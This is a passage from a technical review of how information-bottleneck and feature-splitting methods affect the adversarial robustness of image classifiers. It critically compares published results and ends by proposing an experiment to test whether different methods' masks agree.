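The 2021 masks sort the features of a trained network. Researchers can instead change the training so that the network either discards non-robust information or stores it in separate dimensions. They can use such a network to test whether a clean separation is possible, but not to learn how an ordinary network arranges its features, because the new training changes them.

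### Is compression enough?

The simplest approach is to rely on an information bottleneck alone to remove non-robust features. Its penalty on image information might make a network drop the small details that attacks exploit.

Alemi and colleagues found encouraging signs of this in 2016. On handwritten digits, the C&W attack fooled an ordinary network every time, while networks trained with a bottleneck kept much of their accuracy over a broad range of $\beta$. On ImageNet, the team tried to make each network classify 30 photographs as "soccer ball". The attack worked on all 30 with the ordinary network but on only 17 with the bottleneck. The changes to the images were also much larger with the bottleneck, with an average Euclidean length of 43.27 instead of 6.45.

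Two details weaken this result. All 30 attacks on the bottleneck network still caused a misclassification, though not always as a soccer ball. On the digits, networks stayed surprisingly robust even with $\beta$ close to zero, which gives almost no compression. Alemi and colleagues attribute this to the mathematical form of their output layers, so compression can't fully explain the gains.

### Gradient obfuscation

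FGSM, PGD and C&W all use gradients to determine how to change the pixels. If the loss is nearly flat around an image, or so jagged that its slope there poorly predicts the loss further away, these attacks can miss adversarial examples. This is called gradient obfuscation, and it makes a network look more robust than it is.

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) found evidence that FGSM can overstate the robustness of bottleneck networks. The first evidence came from FGSM attacks on handwritten digits that could change each pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to turn every image solid grey, so no classifier should do better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. Some bottleneck networks did better against FGSM, which means that it was missing much stronger attacks.

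The team then ran a 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.2 and restarted it from different random points. As the number of restarts grew, accuracy fell to zero. With a budget of 0.1 and enough restarts, the bottleneck networks were less robust than an ordinary network.

On CIFAR-10, Korshunova and colleagues studied the conditional entropy bottleneck, a variant with a separate reference distribution for each class. PGD gave misleading results even for undefended networks, some of which scored above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. Korshunova and colleagues therefore combined two improved forms of PGD from AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, an attack that tries the wrong classes one at a time. The undefended networks dropped to 0%. The bottleneck networks' scores varied a lot with the random seed used in training, and the best was 15.8%. The adversarially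 trained ResNet-18 from the previous section scored about 44% under AutoAttack.

Korshunova and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence and that obfuscation probably inflated the earlier results. They are less sure whether bottlenecks help at all. Some networks scored clearly above 0%, but the team couldn't explain the variation between seeds, and imperfect attacks may account for part of it.

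### Newer bottlenecks

Papers have continued to claim robustness since then, and the choice of attack still matters a great deal. *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues, 2024) changes the label term of the variational bound. It replaces the constant label entropy $H(Y)$, which Alemi and colleagues drop, with the entropy of the network's own predictions, capped at $H(Y)$. This discourages overconfidence. The new bound is tighter than one without $H(Y)$, but keeping $H(Y)$ would give a bound at least as tight, so the benefit probably comes from the confidence penalty.

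The table shows their ImageNet results with $\beta = 0.01$.

| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM success, budget 0.1 | FGSM success, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 77.2% | 68.9% | 67.7% |
| Older bound | 72.8% | 53.5% | 62.0% |
| New bound | 75.0% | 57.6% | 64.3% |

The new bound recovers about half of the lost clean accuracy, and both bottlenecks appear to add robustness. However, FGSM succeeded slightly less often against the original network when given a budget five times larger. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack would never do worse with more budget. FGSM must have missed many adversarial examples, so the table can't show how robust these networks are.

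The team's experiments on film reviews are more convincing. DeepWordBug, a black-box attack that misspells words, succeeded 54.3% of the time against the original language model and 27.5% of the time against the best model with the new bound. Black-box attacks don't use the model's gradients, so obfuscation is unlikely to explain the drop. But this result is for text, and the team attacked only 200 reviews.

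*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) combines the bottleneck idea with adversarial training. It trains a small network to imitate two larger ones, one trained on clean images and one trained adversarially. The best version reaches 84.02% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 51.89% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a much better test because, as *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out, it includes the Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

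The 51.89% is little evidence about compression, though, because the loss replaces the penalty on image information with a term that pulls the small network's features towards those of the larger ones. The small network also trains on adversarial examples. Takahashi and colleagues cite research that treats adversarial training as the real source of robustness and imitation as a way of passing it on.

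### Irrelevant features and non-robust features

Even a perfectly optimised bottleneck may not remove non-robust features. Its objective includes the image and the label but no attacker, so it discards information that is irrelevant to the label. Useful non-robust features are, by definition, relevant to the label.

The shape and texture example from the start of the report, with its random measurement $u$, shows the difference. Adding the thickness of a pen stroke as a large but irrelevant feature gives all four combinations:

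| | Hard to change within the budget | Easy to change within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant to the label** | Shape | Texture |
| **Irrelevant to the label** | Stroke thickness | Random measurement $u$ |

Discarding irrelevant features removes the bottom row, while discarding non-robust features removes the right-hand column. Both methods keep shape and drop $u$, but one keeps texture and drops stroke thickness, and the other does the reverse.

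Dropping $u$ can make a network more robust, since an attacker can exploit even a small weight on it. But a bottleneck may keep texture rather than shape, according to a calculation original to this report. The sign of the shape feature matches the label 90% of the time and carries 0.53 bits about it, while the sign of the texture feature matches 95% of the time and carries 0.71 bits. Storing either sign takes one bit of information about the image, so if the representation has room for only one bit, the objective is higher with texture. The small size of the texture doesn't matter, because rescaling a feature leaves its mutual information unchanged.

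Korshunova and colleagues tested a bottleneck on an artificial problem that should favour the robust feature. One measurement ranged from −10 to 10, and its sign always gave the correct label. The other ranged from −1 to 1 and had the correct sign 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would keep only the sign of the larger measurement. The trained network still relied partly on the smaller measurement, and shifting it by 1 could cause errors. In another artificial problem, the bottleneck improved robustness, but only when the network added random noise at test time.

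### Storing the irrelevant part separately

Instead of throwing information away, Pan, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, train a network to produce two representations of an image $X$. $T$ is meant to hold what is relevant to the label $Y$, and $S$ everything else. The loss is

$$L = -I(T;Y) - I(X;S,Y) + I(S;T)$$

The first term rewards $T$ for predicting the label. The middle term rewards $S$ for containing whatever is needed, besides the label, to reconstruct the image. The last term penalises any information that $S$ and $T$ share. Another network estimates this shared information by learning to tell whether a given $S$ and $T$ come from the same image.

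With this method, a classifier of handwritten digits trained on $T$ reaches 98.2% accuracy on test images, while one trained on $S$ reaches 10.1%, about the level of guessing. Combining the $S$ of one image with the $T$ of another gives a digit with the stroke thickness of the first and the identity of the second. So training can separate relevant from irrelevant information almost completely, at least on simple images.

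However, $S$ differs from the non-robust part in the 2021 method. Stroke thickness belongs in $S$, although a small perturbation can hardly change it. Texture belongs in $T$ because it helps predict the label.

$T$ also needn't be robust. Pan and colleagues prove that their loss is lowest when $T$ carries exactly as much information about the image as the label does. $T$ is then just the label in another form. A network could compute it from shape or from texture, and the loss would be the same if both gave the right label on every clean image.

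The team nevertheless reports a large gain in robustness. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, their network classifies 67.8% of the test digits correctly, compared with 4.2% for a network that uses Alemi and colleagues' bottleneck at the same level of compression. This gain needs to be confirmed with a stronger attack, because FGSM badly overestimated the robustness of other bottleneck networks on the same digits.

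Later methods also use two representations. *Disentangled Representation Learning with Transmitted Information Bottleneck* (2023) separates label-related information from information specific to one image and reports better adversarial robustness. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) uses a similar division to address incorrect training labels instead.

### Content and style

*Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Hua, Yan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that robust features are the content of an image and non-robust features are its style. In a photograph of a dog on grass, the dog is the content, and the background, colours and camera angle are the style.

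Style can influence both the image and the prediction, so the team uses an instrumental variable to isolate the effect of content. Their instrument is random noise, which they add to the features. For each noise sample $r_i$, they measure how much the output changes per unit of noise:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{output with noise } r_i - \text{output without noise}}{r_i}$$

The full loss adds a penalty on differences between these slopes to the usual bottleneck:

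$$L = -I(Z;Y) + \alpha I(Z;X) + \beta \sum_{i \neq j} \| w_i - w_j \|$$

Random noise is a better instrument than Kim and colleagues' 2023 attack because, unlike the attack, it is independent of the style. But it is doubtful that the penalty separates style from content (this objection is the report's own). In the team's linear model, style affects the output both directly and through the image, and subtracting two outputs cancels the direct effect. A classifier has no such direct path because it computes its output entirely from the features. If those features mix content and style, the noise disturbs both.

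The penalty is better understood as favoring networks that respond to noise at a steady rate. A linear classifier that used only one texture feature would have the same slope for every noise sample, so its penalty would be zero. The method also returns a single representation, with no separate style part to inspect.

The method seems to improve robustness. On CIFAR-10, with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 28.7%, compared with 18.6% for the ordinary bottleneck and 0% without a defence. Hua and colleagues also checked for signs of obfuscation. PGD was stronger than FGSM, black-box attacks were weaker than attacks using the network's gradients, and accuracy fell to chance or below when the attack budget was very large. Their ordinary bottleneck failed one of these checks, because black-box FGSM reduced its accuracy slightly more than normal FGSM did.

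These checks make the 28.7% more credible than results from FGSM alone. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a stricter checklist that also includes attacks adapted to the defence and proof that each attack has converged. For a network that adds random noise, an adapted attack would average the gradient over many noise samples. Even taken at face value, the method's results are well below those of adversarial training. Hua and colleagues report 35.9% for their method under a 20-step PGD attack and 61.2% for adversarial training.

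### Filtering channels by their dependence on the label

Several methods replace mutual information with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is easier to compute. HSIC measures whether images that are similar in one respect also tend to be similar in another. For a batch of $n$ images, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_X H K_Y H)$$

The table $K_X$ gives the similarity of every pair of images according to $X$, and $K_Y$ does the same for $Y$. The matrix $H$ subtracts the averages, and the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up how much the two tables agree.

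In an example with two dogs and two cats, similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A channel that is high for both dogs and low for both cats has an HSIC of 0.44 with the label. If the channel is instead high for one dog and one cat and low for the other two, its HSIC is 0.

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, add two HSIC terms to the ordinary loss for every layer $Z_j$:

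$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda_x \sum_j \mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z_j) - \lambda_y \sum_j \mathrm{HSIC}(Y, Z_j)$$

The loss penalises dependence on the image and rewards dependence on the label. There is also a proof that a low $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$ limits how much an attack can change the output. The proof assumes two classes and Gaussian inputs, and it bounds the average change as the attack budget shrinks towards zero. It therefore gives reason to expect some benefit at the budgets used in practice, but doesn't guarantee it.

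*IB-RAR* (Xu, Perin and Picek, 2023) uses the same kind of loss and adds a filter. It uses HSIC to measure how much each channel of the last convolutional layer depends on the labels, then zeroes the 5% of channels that depend on them least. In VGG-16, this removes about 26 of the 512 channels.

They justify filtering this layer with the 2021 results of Kim and colleagues, and treat "non-robust" and "unnecessary" as the same thing. Their own experiments cast doubt on this. The table shows how accurately VGG-16, without adversarial training, classifies CIFAR-10 images under a ten-step PGD attack.

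| Training | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| Loss with HSIC terms | 12.39% | 35.86% |

In the ordinary network, removing the channels that depend least on the label made almost no difference. If attacks worked mainly through those channels, the filter should have helped. Xu and colleagues say the filter needs the new loss, because an ordinary network doesn't learn channels that differ clearly in how much they depend on the label. If so, the filter can't find the non-robust part of an ordinary network.

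The 35.86% figure also overstates the method's robustness. When the attacker maximised the full loss, including the HSIC terms, accuracy dropped to 15.38%. With 100 steps instead of ten, this adapted attack left accuracy at 22.64%. A longer attack should normally do at least as much damage, so the attack probably hadn't found the most damaging changes. In a ResNet-18, the method reached only 5.37% accuracy under ordinary PGD.

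The method looks more useful as an addition to adversarial training. It raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained VGG-16 from 42.45% to 45.09% under PGD, and from 37.80% to 41.83% under C&W.

### A learned mask over dimensions

*H-SPLID* (Miklautz, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to building a mask like the 2021 one into training. The network computes a feature vector for each image, and a mask divides the vector's dimensions into a salient part $z_s$ and a non-salient part $z_n$. Only $z_s$ reaches the classifier. Unlike the 2021 masks, this one is the same for every image, so it can't leak the labels of test images.

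The loss has five terms, each with its own weight:

$$L = \lambda_{ce} L_{CE} + \lambda_s L_s + \lambda_n L_n + \rho_s\, \mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z_s) + \rho_n\, \mathrm{HSIC}(Y, Z_n)$$

$L_s$ pulls the salient features of each image towards the average for its class, while $L_n$ pulls the non-salient features towards the average for all images. The HSIC terms reduce how much the salient part depends on the image and how much the non-salient part depends on the label.

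Training alternates between updating the network and updating the mask. For dimension $i$, let $V_i$ be its total variation across images and $W_i$ the variation that remains within classes. The best mask value is

$$m_i = \frac{\lambda_n V_i}{\lambda_s W_i + \lambda_n V_i}$$

After training, dimensions with values above 0.5 become salient and the others non-salient. Unlike the 2021 threshold, the formula doesn't depend on a dimension's scale, because rescaling changes $V_i$ and $W_i$ by the same factor.

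The formula also determines which dimensions the mask keeps. (The rest of this argument is original reasoning.) A dimension is salient, and so kept, if $W_i / V_i$ is below $\lambda_n / \lambda_s$. If $\lambda_s$ is four times as large as $\lambda_n$, the mask keeps dimensions with less than 25% of their variation within classes. In the shape and texture example, that share is 36% for shape and 19% for texture. If these were two fixed dimensions, the mask would keep texture, the non-robust feature, and discard shape. In practice, the network changes its features during training, so the outcome could differ, but the formula does not measure what an attacker can do.

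The experiments mostly test whether the network ignores irrelevant parts of the image. In one, each image contains two handwritten digits and the label gives only the left one. A PGD attack on the right digit, with no effective limit on the size of the change, reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 96.86% to 31.76%, but H-SPLID's only from 97.14% to 87.46%. The non-salient part alone predicted the left digit correctly 8.57% of the time, no better than guessing.

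The team also used photographs of bears, elephants, giraffes and zebras, and attacked either the background or the whole image. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for networks trained without adversarial examples. The middle row shows Wang and colleagues' method.

| Method | Clean images | Background, budget 3/255 | Whole image, budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.1% | 26.4% | 20.9% |
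| HSIC terms on every layer | 97.1% | 31.4% | 25.2% |
| H-SPLID | 97.9% | 52.6% | 48.8% |

The gain on whole images is notable because that attack can also change the animal. But the perturbation budget of 2/255 is only a quarter of the usual one for CIFAR-10, and guessing among four classes would give 25% accuracy. Miklautz and colleagues ran the "rand" version of AutoAttack, which leaves out the gradient-free Square Attack, so gradient obfuscation could still account for some of the difference.

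Both ways of separating the dimensions contribute to robustness. Under a PGD attack on the background, accuracy was 33.75% with the ordinary loss, 43.69% with only the two averaging terms added, 42.71% with only the HSIC terms added, and 57.12% with all of them added.

Miklautz and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a feature from its context if the two always appear together. If every zebra in the training set stood on dry grass, the method would treat the grass as salient. Useful non-robust features pose a similar problem because they also correlate with the class, though imperfectly. Restricting an attack to the animal and measuring how far each dimension moves would show whether the salient dimensions are harder to change than the rest.

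## Does the split stay the same across settings, networks and methods?

A split that reflects how a network works should stay much the same under changes unrelated to the network, such as a new random seed or a somewhat different penalty weight. Other methods that look for the same two parts should roughly agree with it. Researchers have published accuracies and channel counts for different settings, but almost nothing about whether the same channels end up in the same part.

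### Changing the penalty weight

Kim and colleagues ran the 2021 method with a range of values for $\beta$, the weight on the information penalty. As $\beta$ rose, the robust part steadily lost channels to the non-robust part. The robust part's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the non-robust part became more accurate. In some of the CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks, the part labelled robust predicted the true label less accurately than the non-robust part once $\beta$ passed 5.

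They infer that a suitable $\beta$ isolates the robust channels, and that a $\beta$ that is too large stops the bottleneck from separating the features accurately. By their explanation, a few robust channels then end up in the non-robust part and make it more accurate.

However, the algorithm as printed would produce the swap whatever the channels were like (this argument is original reasoning). With a large enough $\beta$, the penalty keeps every channel's noise at or below the threshold, so the non-robust part becomes the whole feature map. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, that part would classify 79.7% of clean images correctly. The robust part would be empty, so the network would predict the same class for every image and score 10%. At the $\beta$ that Kim and colleagues chose, the non-robust part scored 34.8% and the robust part 99.9%, so the non-robust part must overtake the robust part at some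 larger $\beta$.

In the method's favour, the crossing is well outside the range of values they used, 0.3 to 1.0. But the robust part could stay the more accurate one over that range without containing the same channels. Suppose 200 of 512 channels count as robust at one $\beta$ and 100 at a larger one. All 100 would be among the earlier 200 if $\beta$ only moves a cutoff along a fixed ranking, but only about 39 would be if the fit picks channels at random. The published counts are consistent with both cases, so they can't show whether the same channels stay robust.

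Kim and colleagues also chose $\beta$ for CIFAR-10 and SVHN from these accuracy curves. Because each fit uses the true label, the $\beta$ that gives the most accurate robust part may be the one at which the masks leak the label most. Choosing the $\beta$ at which repeated fits agree best would be safer, since it doesn't involve accuracy.

Kim and colleagues fitted masks to clean images and to attacked versions of them for separate experiments, but they don't report how much the two sets of masks overlap. Checking this would need no new fits. If a barely visible attack moves many channels from one part to the other, attacks can easily change which channels count as robust.

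### The reversal on standard networks

With standard training, the non-robust part was instead more accurate than the robust part, and few channels counted as robust. Kim and colleagues explain that a standard network uses any feature that predicts the label, robust or not, so a method that sorts features by how well they predict can't separate the two kinds.

The premise fits the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, in which non-robust features alone were enough for fairly accurate classification. But it also suggests that a correct split of a standard network could have a very accurate non-robust part, in which case the reversal might be a success. Kim and colleagues count the reversal as a failure because they expect the robust part to predict better. If a method's users discard the networks where that expectation fails, the accuracies on the remaining networks are a weak test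 of the method.

If the method does fail on standard networks, this limits what it can explain. Kim and colleagues want to identify the cause of adversarial examples, and standard networks are the easiest to fool.

Another possible explanation is the number of channels that pass the threshold. When few pass, the non-robust part is almost the whole feature map and should be about as accurate as the network. The number could depend on the size of the activations, because the fit starts every channel at the same noise level and large activations can raise the threshold above that level.

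One could test this by dividing all the activations at the cut by ten and multiplying them by ten before the next layer. The network's predictions would stay the same, and so would the split if the optimisation had converged. If many more channels became robust, the reversal would be partly due to incomplete optimisation. To check whether the split of a standard network is correct, one could keep the masks fixed and test them on attacked images. If it is, the non-robust part should lose much more of its accuracy than random sets of the same number of channels.

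### Different methods, different definitions

The methods described so far sort different things and use different definitions of "non-robust". The last column of the table lists the robust part, or its nearest equivalent, first.

| Method | Unit | Separate split for each image? | Use of labels | Meaning of "non-robust" | Accuracy of each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 bottleneck, Kim and colleagues | Channel | Yes | True label of every image, including test images | Fitted noise at or below the threshold | 99.4%, 20.6% (CIFAR-10, PGD) |
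| FSR, Kim and colleagues | Single activation | Yes | Training only | Supports the likeliest wrong class | 45.8%, 28.4% (CIFAR-10, AutoAttack) |
| A3, Gonçalves and colleagues | Channel | Yes | Training only | No fixed meaning; the mask selects these channels | 46.6%, 15.1% (CIFAR-10, AutoAttack) |
| Disentangled bottleneck, Pan and colleagues | Separate learned representation | No | Training only | Irrelevant to the label | 98.2%, 10.1% (clean digits) |
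| H-SPLID, Miklautz and colleagues | Dimension of the feature vector | No | Training only | Varies too much within classes | 97.1%, 8.6% (clean pairs of digits) |

The accuracies come from different networks, datasets and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. More importantly, the methods define the two parts differently, so two methods can put the same channel in opposite parts without either being wrong. For example, a channel might respond to a green background and change little under any small change to the pixels. In a photograph of a deer, FSR would classify this channel as non-robust if it supported the class "frog". H-SPLID would keep it as salient if every deer in the training set stood on grass and other animals didn't. A method that measured stability under attack would classify it as robust in both cases.

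No published study seems to have compared two splitting methods' masks on the same network. Kim and colleagues compared their FSR module with three earlier defences, but only on accuracy. Two of these defences, CAS and CIFS, switch off channels that they classify as harmful. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 networks with CAS and CIFS reached 44.23% and 43.94% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 44.11% for the network without a module. These scores don't show whether the two defences switch off the same channels.

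Attribution research has already measured overlap between methods directly. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) compared the sets of pixels that different methods select to explain the same predictions, using the Dice score (twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two sets). Methods that mask parts of the image scored between 0.56 and 0.78 against each other, but their highest scores against the paper's own method were between 0.2 and 0.47. So methods with the same purpose can select quite different pixels, and the same could easily be true of masks over channels.

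### Sorting by measured change

None of the methods in the table measures how far a disturbance of the image moves each unit. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, do this for image corruptions such as fog, blur and noise. They call the route from the image to one unit a pathway, and score each pathway $P$ by how much its output changes relative to the change in the image:

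$$\text{score}(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{\lVert P(\tilde{x}) - P(x)\rVert}{\lVert \tilde{x} - x\rVert}\right]$$

Here, $x$ is a clean image, $\tilde{x}$ is its corrupted version, and the average is over all images. The team scored the pathways in the first stage of a trained ResNet-18 and split them into stable and unstable halves. They set one half to zero at a time and trained a new linear classifier at the end of the network on clean images. Accuracy fell less from clean to corrupted images when they kept the stable half, and further tests on 15 types of corruption gave the same result.

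This is better evidence for a real split than the accuracies of the 2021 method. The score uses no labels, and averaging over images gives one split for the whole dataset, so the masks can't leak the label of a test image. The size of a fall in accuracy can still mislead, because a half that falls from 50% to 40% loses less than one that falls from 70% to 55% but is less accurate on both kinds of image.

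Tolerance to fog also doesn't necessarily mean tolerance to adversarial attack. Yang and colleagues caution that findings about adversarial perturbations may not carry over to corruptions, and the reverse caution seems just as reasonable. Computing the same score with PGD in place of fog would directly measure how well each channel withstands attack.

They also found that the share of stable features shrinks in deeper layers, under both Gaussian noise and fog. The choice of layer could therefore also change a split. Kim and colleagues left lower layers to future work.

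### Are channels the right unit?

All these comparisons assume that each unit is either robust or not. But a network can store a feature as a mixture of channels, and the result then depends on which mixtures happen to align with individual channels.

Suppose that two features, shape and texture, both equal 1 for a clean photograph. An attack leaves shape at 1 and moves texture to −1. The network can store the pair in two channels directly, or it can rotate the axes so that each channel holds a mixture:

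| Rotation | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Size of change under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Shape | Texture | 0 and 2 |
| 30° | 0.87 shape + 0.5 texture | −0.5 shape + 0.87 texture | 1 and 1.73 |
| 60° | 0.5 shape + 0.87 texture | −0.87 shape + 0.5 texture | 1.73 and 1 |

Channel 1 looks more robust at 0° and 30°, and channel 2 at 60°, but the two channels together hold the same information at all three angles, and a linear layer after them can undo the rotation exactly. A mask over channels separates the two features only at 0°. At 30°, keeping only channel 1 doesn't isolate shape, because the attack still moves that channel from 1.37 to 0.37.

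Channels in real networks can't always be rotated so freely. A rectifier acts on each channel separately, so rotating the channels just before it changes what the network computes, and training may favour some directions over others. But after the final pooling step of a ResNet-18, only a linear layer remains, and its weights can be adjusted to cancel any rotation there, leaving the output unchanged.

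### More features than channels

Rotating the axes back would solve the problem if every feature could have its own direction at right angles to the others. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the simple example of a ResNet-18 for ImageNet, which computes scores for 1,000 classes from only 512 channels.

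If each feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length one, the activations are the sum of all the $a_i v_i$. Reading out feature $j$ along its own direction then gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations. The sum is interference from the other features. On ordinary images it stays small because most features are inactive, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 50 features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1, raising each by 0.2 shifts the readout of $j$ by 1.

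This possibility challenges the idea of sorting features into robust and non-robust groups at all. Feature $j$ might be hard to change by itself but still give a false reading because it overlaps with its neighbours. The weakness would then come from the overlap rather than from a separate group of brittle features.

Stevinson and colleagues show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial attacks, though it isn't necessary. In small linear networks, they calculated the best attack from the overlaps between features and compared it with the attacks that PGD found. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and about 0 is typical of random ones.

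### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks become easier to attack as they store more features per dimension, though it made only tentative claims about how much this explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in both directions. Their toy network compressed 100 artificial features into 20 units and reconstructed them. Making the features active less often increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced both.

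For real networks, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained ImageNet networks more accurately than those of a standard one. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. However, the robust networks' activations may instead vary along fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to rebuild even if no features overlapped. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they couldn't test whether superposition causes the vulnerability in real networks, because they had no way to change it directly.

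*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* offers a mechanism, using a similar toy network with 100 features labelled in advance as "robust" or "non-robust". The 30 robust features are multiplied by 6 and the 70 non-robust ones by 0.2. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels tested. With standard training, a network kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

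The match is striking, but the design makes robust and non-robust features unusually easy to tell apart. At the highest sparsity level, the published settings imply that an active non-robust feature has a value of about 0.19 and that the attack budget is roughly 0.9. That budget is enough to erase all the non-robust features active in a typical input at once. The network also reconstructs its input instead of predicting a class, so the experiment can't show non-robust features helping to predict a label, which is what makes them interesting in a classifier.

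Results on real classifiers are less uniform. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, counted "effective features" from the activity of a sparse autoencoder. If $p_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the total activity, the count is

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

so 1,000 equally active directions count as 1,000 features, and rarely active directions add little. Dividing $F$ by the number of channels gives the measure of superposition. Adversarial training increased it for easy tasks and wide networks, and reduced it for hard tasks and narrow ones. In a full-width ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it cut the number of effective features by up to half in the early layers and multiplied it by up to four in the deep ones.

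The increase in deep layers is a problem for splitting methods, because most of them split the representation at those layers. If the measure is right, adversarial training may leave more features mixed together in the channels that the 2021 method is meant to sort.

The two sets of findings may be compatible, since Gorton and Lewis studied the harder ImageNet task. But the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such studies use different proxies for the number of features and observe different trends. According to the survey, it is still an open question whether reducing overlap in a network of fixed size can improve robustness without harming performance.

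Sorting the directions found by a sparse autoencoder might work better than sorting channels, but the split would also need to stay the same when the autoencoder changes. Bereska and colleagues warn that autoencoders trained from different starting points can give different feature counts for the same network.

### A test of stability

The most useful next experiment would fix one network and compare the masks themselves. The following design is a proposal, not a published protocol.

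1. Freeze an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and choose its last convolutional layer, with 512 channels. Repeat everything on a standard network.
2. Run each method with several random seeds. The 2021 method needs only new noise. FSR normally trains along with the classifier, so here one would train only its separation module and the auxiliary classifier. H-SPLID's mask formula can be applied to the average activation of each frozen channel.
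3. Add a direct score, namely how far PGD moves each channel relative to that channel's usual spread across images.
4. Rank the channels by each method's score and keep the top half, so that all masks have the same size. For FSR, first average the mask values over each channel's positions. For the 2021 method, rank by noise relative to natural variance, which avoids its dependence on channel scale.
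5. For each pair of masks, compute the intersection-over-union (IoU), which is the number of channels in both masks divided by the number in at least one.

An IoU means little without a comparison with chance. If two random masks each keep a share $p$ of the channels, they share about $p^2$ of all channels and cover $2p - p^2$ between them, so

$$\text{IoU by chance} \approx \frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

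| Share of channels that each mask keeps | IoU by chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.82 |

An IoU of 0.8 would therefore not be evidence of agreement if both methods kept 90% of the channels. If each mask keeps half of 512 channels, about 95% of random pairs have an IoU between 0.30 and 0.37, so even one pair with an IoU of 0.5 would be far above chance. In such a pair, about a third of the channels kept by each mask would still be missing from the other.

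The overlap between runs of the same method with different seeds shows how much agreement to expect between methods. If two runs of the 2021 method on the same photograph overlap by only 0.4, a low overlap with FSR could reflect noise in the fit rather than a difference in how the two methods define robustness.

Methods can also agree for trivial reasons. Suppose 100 of the 512 channels are always zero and both methods put them all in the non-robust part. Even if each method then picks its 256 robust channels at random from the other 412, the expected IoU is about 0.45. A fair baseline would therefore shuffle the masks only among channels with similar activity.

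Comparing different networks is harder because channel 17 in one network has no particular relation to channel 17 in another. One could pair channels whose activations rise and fall together over the same images, but some may have no partner if the second network stores the same features in rotated form. Comparing the directions that each split keeps would then be better. There is some reason to expect common structure, since Stevinson and colleagues found that the share of attacks transferring from one toy network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature directions became more alike.

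Two methods can share the same bias, so high overlap between their masks would not show that the masks are right. One could check the masks by building a small classifier with planted robust and non-robust features, both useful for predicting the label, and storing them first in separate channels, then in rotated ones, and finally in superposition. A method that finds the planted features only in the first case depends on how the network arranges its channels.
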